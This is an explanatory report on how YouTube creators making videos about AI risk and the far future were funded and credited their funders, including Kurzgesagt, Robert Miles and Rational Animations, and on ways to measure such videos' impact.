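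Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by successful actions per view, by Abramovitch's three weights, and by two more weights for originality and for filling a gap. A video with no call to action would score zero. Most of Miles's videos would score close to zero, even though several people in the field credit him with their careers. Trazzi recognised that this might make the approach short-sighted, and suggested comparing videos only with others that have the same purpose, such as introducing the subject or getting viewers to act.

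The Existential Risk Observatory, one of SFF's grantees, surveys people about whether AI threatens human survival and records how many change their minds after seeing an article or video. Its founder reported that an average of 22% changed their minds and kept the new view. He estimated that the group's work, mostly through newspapers and magazines, had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people and drawn 254 minutes of attention per dollar.

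Survey results are much closer than watch time to what a funder wants to know, and the observatory has already surveyed viewers of some YouTube videos. The total of 1.8 million is harder to believe because it relies on circulation figures, which the founder said were probably high, and many people who receive a newspaper never read a particular article in it. He also assumed one to two minutes of reading per article. His figures imply that changing one person's mind costs roughly 2 to 4 cents, and that at 4 cents each, a campaign could convince every adult in the United States for about $10 million.

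Survey participants have also agreed to give their attention, whereas YouTube viewers can leave at any moment. A fairer test would be to show an AI safety video to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated video to another, then ask both groups the same questions some months later. This would cost little compared with the $100,000 or more it took to make some of these videos.

Another reader described an interactive video workshop he had made himself, which asks people at the beginning and end how important the AI revolution is. The share who compared it to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%, but he asked the second time immediately after the workshop, when people are most likely to give the answer the presenter seems to want. YouTube allows videos in which viewers choose what happens next, so a creator could build similar questions into one.

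Some useful evidence already exists but is not public. Trazzi pointed out that Miles had recently made a video about careers in AI safety with a link to 80,000 Hours, which could check whether more people visited its advice pages afterwards. ControlAI could make a similar check for each creator it has worked with, and publish the number of emails beside the number of views.

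## How the channels named their funders

Viewers can sometimes learn who paid for a video from the video itself, its description or the maker's website. Otherwise they have to search the funder's list of grants, which is difficult without knowing the funder's name. Robert Miles and Kurzgesagt publicly named a philanthropic funder. Rational Animations thanked a campaign group at the end of one video, when Open Philanthropy was also paying for its animation.

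### Grants, contracts and advertisements

Kurzgesagt's page for prospective partners describes several arrangements that a credit can refer to. The studio thanks the Gates Foundation for a 2025 grant towards "free & independently produced videos". It offers to credit sponsors who cover the production costs of a particular video. It also sells "sponsored endcards", which promote a company's product at the end of a video.

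A general grant lets the creator choose the subjects, so the funder's influence comes mostly from the creator's hope of another grant. Under a contract, the two sides can agree on the subject before work begins. If a video ends by asking viewers to join the organisation that funded it, that organisation has bought part of the video's content.

YouTube lets creators mark a video as containing paid promotion, which puts a short notice on screen at the start. The notice doesn't show who paid or what they paid for, so viewers still need a credit from the creator.

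### Robert Miles

On the podcast Clearer Thinking in May 2021, Miles said he was grateful to his Patreon supporters and to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), "who have given me a grant to produce my work". He didn't say how much the grant was, but he said it let him make good videos without having to chase views.

By then, the LTFF had published the size of both of Miles's grants and Oliver Habryka's reasons for them, so anyone who caught the fund's name could look up these details. Miles made this acknowledgement on someone else's podcast, so people who only watched his YouTube channel would have missed it. He did not mention that the fund hoped his videos would attract future researchers, though later in the interview he said he wanted viewers to do more than watch.

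EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to the fund's successor and links separately to the old fund's page, so looking up the old fund now takes an extra step.

### Kurzgesagt and *The Last Human*

Kurzgesagt credited Open Philanthropy much more visibly. In the description of *The Last Human*, a 13-minute video released on 28 June 2022, the studio wrote that it had made the video "in partnership with the Open Philanthropy Project". On its website, where the video is titled *The Last Human on Earth*, the studio called it "sponsored by Open Philanthropy, because we share an interest" in humanity's far future.

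This identifies at least one video that Open Philanthropy paid for.

Viewers could also learn about the funding by watching. In *Kurzgesagt The Last Human Youtube*, a LessWrong post recommending the video, a viewer wrote that support from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute "became apparent from the video itself". The institute was an Oxford research centre and may have contributed advice instead of money.

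"Partnership" could mean that the two organisations made the video together. "Sponsored" is closer to what Open Philanthropy described, a contract under which it paid Kurzgesagt to produce the videos. Viewers cannot tell from either word that the contract covered several videos over two years.

Shortly after release, when the video had about 166,000 views, its description opened with a link to a page about longtermism at 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored the video, was also by far the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, but the credit did not explain this connection. A later copy of the description opened with Kurzgesagt's list of sources. By then the video had 12.4 million views, slightly more than the channel's average, so the sponsorship doesn't seem to have hurt its popularity.

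Viewers cannot tell from Kurzgesagt's style who paid for a video. A LessWrong viewer found it "a bizarre experience" to see a company's advertisement with the same animation and narrator as the studio's own videos.

### The dispute over Kurzgesagt's funding

In December 2022 a YouTube channel called The Hated One released a video accusing Kurzgesagt of having been "basically bought off by billionaires". The channel estimated that Kurzgesagt had received $7 million from billionaires' funds, twice the $3.5 million it thought supporters had ever given the studio through Patreon. The sources it listed dealt largely with disease, poverty and climate change, areas in which the Gates Foundation is a major funder.

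About $6.2 million of the $7 million is easy to confirm. Open Philanthropy's first two contracts came to about $5.6 million, and the Gates Foundation gave $570,000 in 2015. The Templeton Foundation also gave a smaller grant. The comparison with Patreon is less fair because it leaves out the studio's merchandise sales and advertising revenue.

The critic probably had firm figures for Open Philanthropy's money only because Open Philanthropy chose to publish them. Kurzgesagt's staff had reviewed the funder's page for the first contract, so they knew that anyone could look up the amount. That makes it hard to argue that Kurzgesagt was hiding the money.

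A more reasonable complaint is that viewers could easily miss the credits. *How the Gates Foundation and Kurzgesagt Provide Propaganda for a Curious Internet*, an unsigned Daily Tidings article repeating the critic's case, accepts that Kurzgesagt disclosed its Gates Foundation funding. The article objects that the channel did so "only in fleeting moments like the last seconds of a video" or briefly in the description. Many people never read a description or watch to the end. A spoken credit near the beginning would reach more of them and let them take the funding into account as they watched.

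Kurzgesagt replied on 23 January 2023 that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers, including through advertising, and 24% from sponsorships and grants. It said that it did its own research, always gave its sources, and banned editorial influence in every deal. It also said that it was using Open Philanthropy's money for translations and TikTok videos. Open Philanthropy's records list both uses, along with new videos about effective altruism and the long-run future.

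The critic's total and the studio's percentages can both be right. If Kurzgesagt had received all $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy by the end of 2022, its income over the three years must have been at least $23 million for the 24% to be accurate. That is nearly $8 million a year, which is plausible for a studio of about seventy people. If it had received only part of the money by then, its income could have been lower.

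The three-year average may understate how dependent the studio had become on sponsors and grants. Open Philanthropy awarded the studio its first contract in December 2021, so most of the period had passed before any of that money arrived. In 2022 alone, sponsors and grants could have provided much more than 24% of the studio's income.

Neither side settled the question of editorial influence. The critic showed that wealthy donors had paid for videos on subjects they cared about, but not that they had changed a script. Kurzgesagt described a clause in its contracts, but its answer would have been much more convincing if it had published the clause and shown how it handled a sponsor's comments on a draft.

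The controversy did not end the relationship. Four months later, Open Philanthropy awarded the studio its third contract.

### Rational Animations and ControlAI

Rational Animations released *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, its video with ControlAI, on 2 May 2025. The narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI for making this explainer possible" and tells viewers, "It's because of their support that you can watch it now!" He then asks them to visit ControlAI's website and join its movement. The credit clearly identifies the sponsor and its interest in the subject but does not give the amount of support.

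The studio gave more detail in the LessWrong post that accompanied the video, *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*. Arthur Frost, one of the studio's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a written case that AI could cause human extinction, with "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration from ControlAI". Rational Animations therefore gave its sponsor a part in writing the argument, as well as the request at the end. The narrator thanked ControlAI for its support but did not mention that it helped write the script.

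The narrator adds that the subject "has always been important to us". This reassures viewers that the studio was not just repeating a sponsor's opinion, and its many other videos about AI support that. But "always" seems somewhat overstated, since *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) gave the channel's mission as making videos about rationality and effective altruism.

The script doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, whose two-year grant for the studio's animation costs was still running. ControlAI may have paid for the whole video, or the grant may have covered some of the artists' wages. A viewer who heard only the credit would probably assume ControlAI had paid for everything.

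The studio's head, Writer, also discussed money or work in several places without naming Open Philanthropy. In a comment to potential contractors, Writer said the studio had funding until about March but did not say from whom. The post *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing* advertises the studio's services without mentioning its existing funders. These omissions are not evidence of concealment, since the studio may well credit Open Philanthropy in its video descriptions or on its website.

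Rational Animations confirmed its grant total to Marcus Abramovitch, giving the public a more exact figure than Kurzgesagt or Miles had. But it did not publish a list of donors, and the known awards fall about $1.2 million short of the total.

When he introduced the channel in 2021, Writer promised to credit authors whose articles he adapted. But crediting Holden Karnofsky as the author behind *The Most Important Century: The Animation* would not by itself tell viewers that Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, was also supporting the studio.

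### Objections to the call to action

The ControlAI video's sponsorship was plain, so the criticism on LessWrong concerned its call to action. The reader who had warned about betraying viewers' trust, and who evidently helps run LessWrong, told Writer that the objection was partly to ControlAI itself. People who followed the link might later see ControlAI campaigning against deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people). The reader thought ControlAI wanted to ban deepfakes mainly to slow AI development and was not open about it. Viewers who found out might feel taken advantage of, which would make it harder to cooperate on the larger risks.

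The reader gave no evidence in the discussion for this account of ControlAI's motives, but their more general objection doesn't depend on it. They would avoid directing an audience to almost any single organisation, and compared this to LessWrong's policy of keeping advertisements and job postings for particular organisations off its front page. The reader regretted that LessWrong had made an exception for its parent organisation's fundraising appeal.

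Another reader asked which organisations would count as trustworthy enough, and pointed out that staying trustworthy is easier for those that say little in public. This is a problem for the strict policy because the organisations best able to give viewers something to do are often those that campaign, and campaigning gives people more to object to.

Disclosure can't fully answer the first reader's concern, since a viewer who knows who paid for a video may still trust the sponsor because they trust the channel. Rational Animations could have reduced the problem by listing several organisations, or by recommending an action that did not involve joining one, though ControlAI might then have had less reason to pay.

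Sponsorship can also change how viewers interpret ordinary mistakes. One reader called the script's use of the universal approximation theorem "dishonest", then withdrew the word when another suggested that the writers might have misunderstood it. If a campaign group helped write a script, viewers have a harder time telling whether an error is accidental, so the studio has more reason to have someone unconnected with the sponsor check the script.

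Funding was not among the main complaints about AI in Context's first two videos, according to the team's summary of viewers' comments. Some viewers called the videos alarmist or too speculative, and others disagreed about whether the MechaHitler video was too hard or too soft on Elon Musk. Viewers who doubted the videos' message apparently objected to the argument or the tone rather than the funding.

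### AI in Context and the SB 1047 documentary

80,000 Hours publicly identifies itself as the producer of AI in Context, including in the title of its forum post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. Viewers have to check the charity's donor page, which lists Coefficient Giving, to find the original source of the money. 80,000 Hours has published the cost of each of the first two long videos but not how much of it each donor paid. It may not be able to, because the money came from its general budget.

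The channel's calls to action mostly lead to 80,000 Hours, the charity that runs it. This is self-promotion, which viewers can recognise if they know who runs the channel. Viewers are less likely to know that the charity's largest donor also supports many of the organisations where the charity might help them find work.

Michaël Trazzi gave the fullest account of a single production's funding. He published the accounts on Manifund for his SB 1047 documentary, listing each source of money and the amount it gave. Some of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the disclosure helps viewers judge a film about AI regulation.

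He wrote the accounts to help other film-makers and funders learn from the project. People watching the documentary on YouTube could easily miss the accounts, so a short list of funders in the film's description would help those viewers more than detailed accounts on another site.

### Comparing the credits with the funders' records

The table lists where each funder's name appeared and how soon after the award.

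| Production and funder | Where the name appeared | Amount public? | Time after the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles: LTFF | Podcast interview, May 2021 | In the fund's records | 8 months after the second grant |
| Kurzgesagt: Open Philanthropy | Video, description and website | In the funder's records | 6 months after the first contract |
| Rational Animations: Open Philanthropy | Funder's records | In the funder's records | No dated credit in the script or posts described above |
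| Rational Animations: ControlAI | Spoken credit and LessWrong post, May 2025 | No | Payment date not public |
| AI in Context: Coefficient Giving | 80,000 Hours' donor page | Only as a total for the charity | No separate award for the channel |
| SB 1047 documentary: Manifund and others | Trazzi's public accounts, 2025 | Yes, for each source | Within months |

Kurzgesagt's delay is probably just the time it took to make the video. The studio said it was spending about 1,200 hours on each one in 2021. Miles's delay is weak evidence of how open he was, because it depends on when the podcast invited him, and he may have thanked the fund elsewhere first.

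Open Philanthropy's entries for Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations give amounts and general subjects but don't name any videos, while Kurzgesagt's credit identifies a video but gives no amount. Someone trying to find out what the money produced needs both the funder's records and the creators' credits, and for most of Open Philanthropy's video spending only the funder's records are easy to find.

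Open Philanthropy expected only some of Kurzgesagt's short clips to cover its own subjects. Without a credit on each clip, viewers can't tell whether the funder wanted a video on that subject or was just helping the studio publish in a new format.

Viewers also learn little from the credits about why the funder paid. Kurzgesagt told viewers that it shared Open Philanthropy's interest in the far future. In its record of the third contract, Open Philanthropy placed the work under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". It gave the same reason for its $1,000,000 grant to Rational Animations. An interest in the future is compatible with a wish to recruit people, but viewers may want to know about that wish when a video links to a careers charity.

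A creator could use two sentences under a video to name the funder and say what it paid for and what it hoped viewers would do. The amount matters less to most viewers. If a creator gives it, also stating what share of the channel's income it makes up would help viewers judge how much the creator depends on the funder. A $60,000 grant may be most of one person's income, while a contract worth millions may be a small part of a large studio's.

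Creators would also need to keep such a credit up to date. Funders sometimes revise an amount, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2024 grant to Rational Animations, which Good Ventures now lists at €1,370,000. Funders can also change their names, and the "Open Philanthropy Project" named in the description of *The Last Human* is now called Coefficient Giving.
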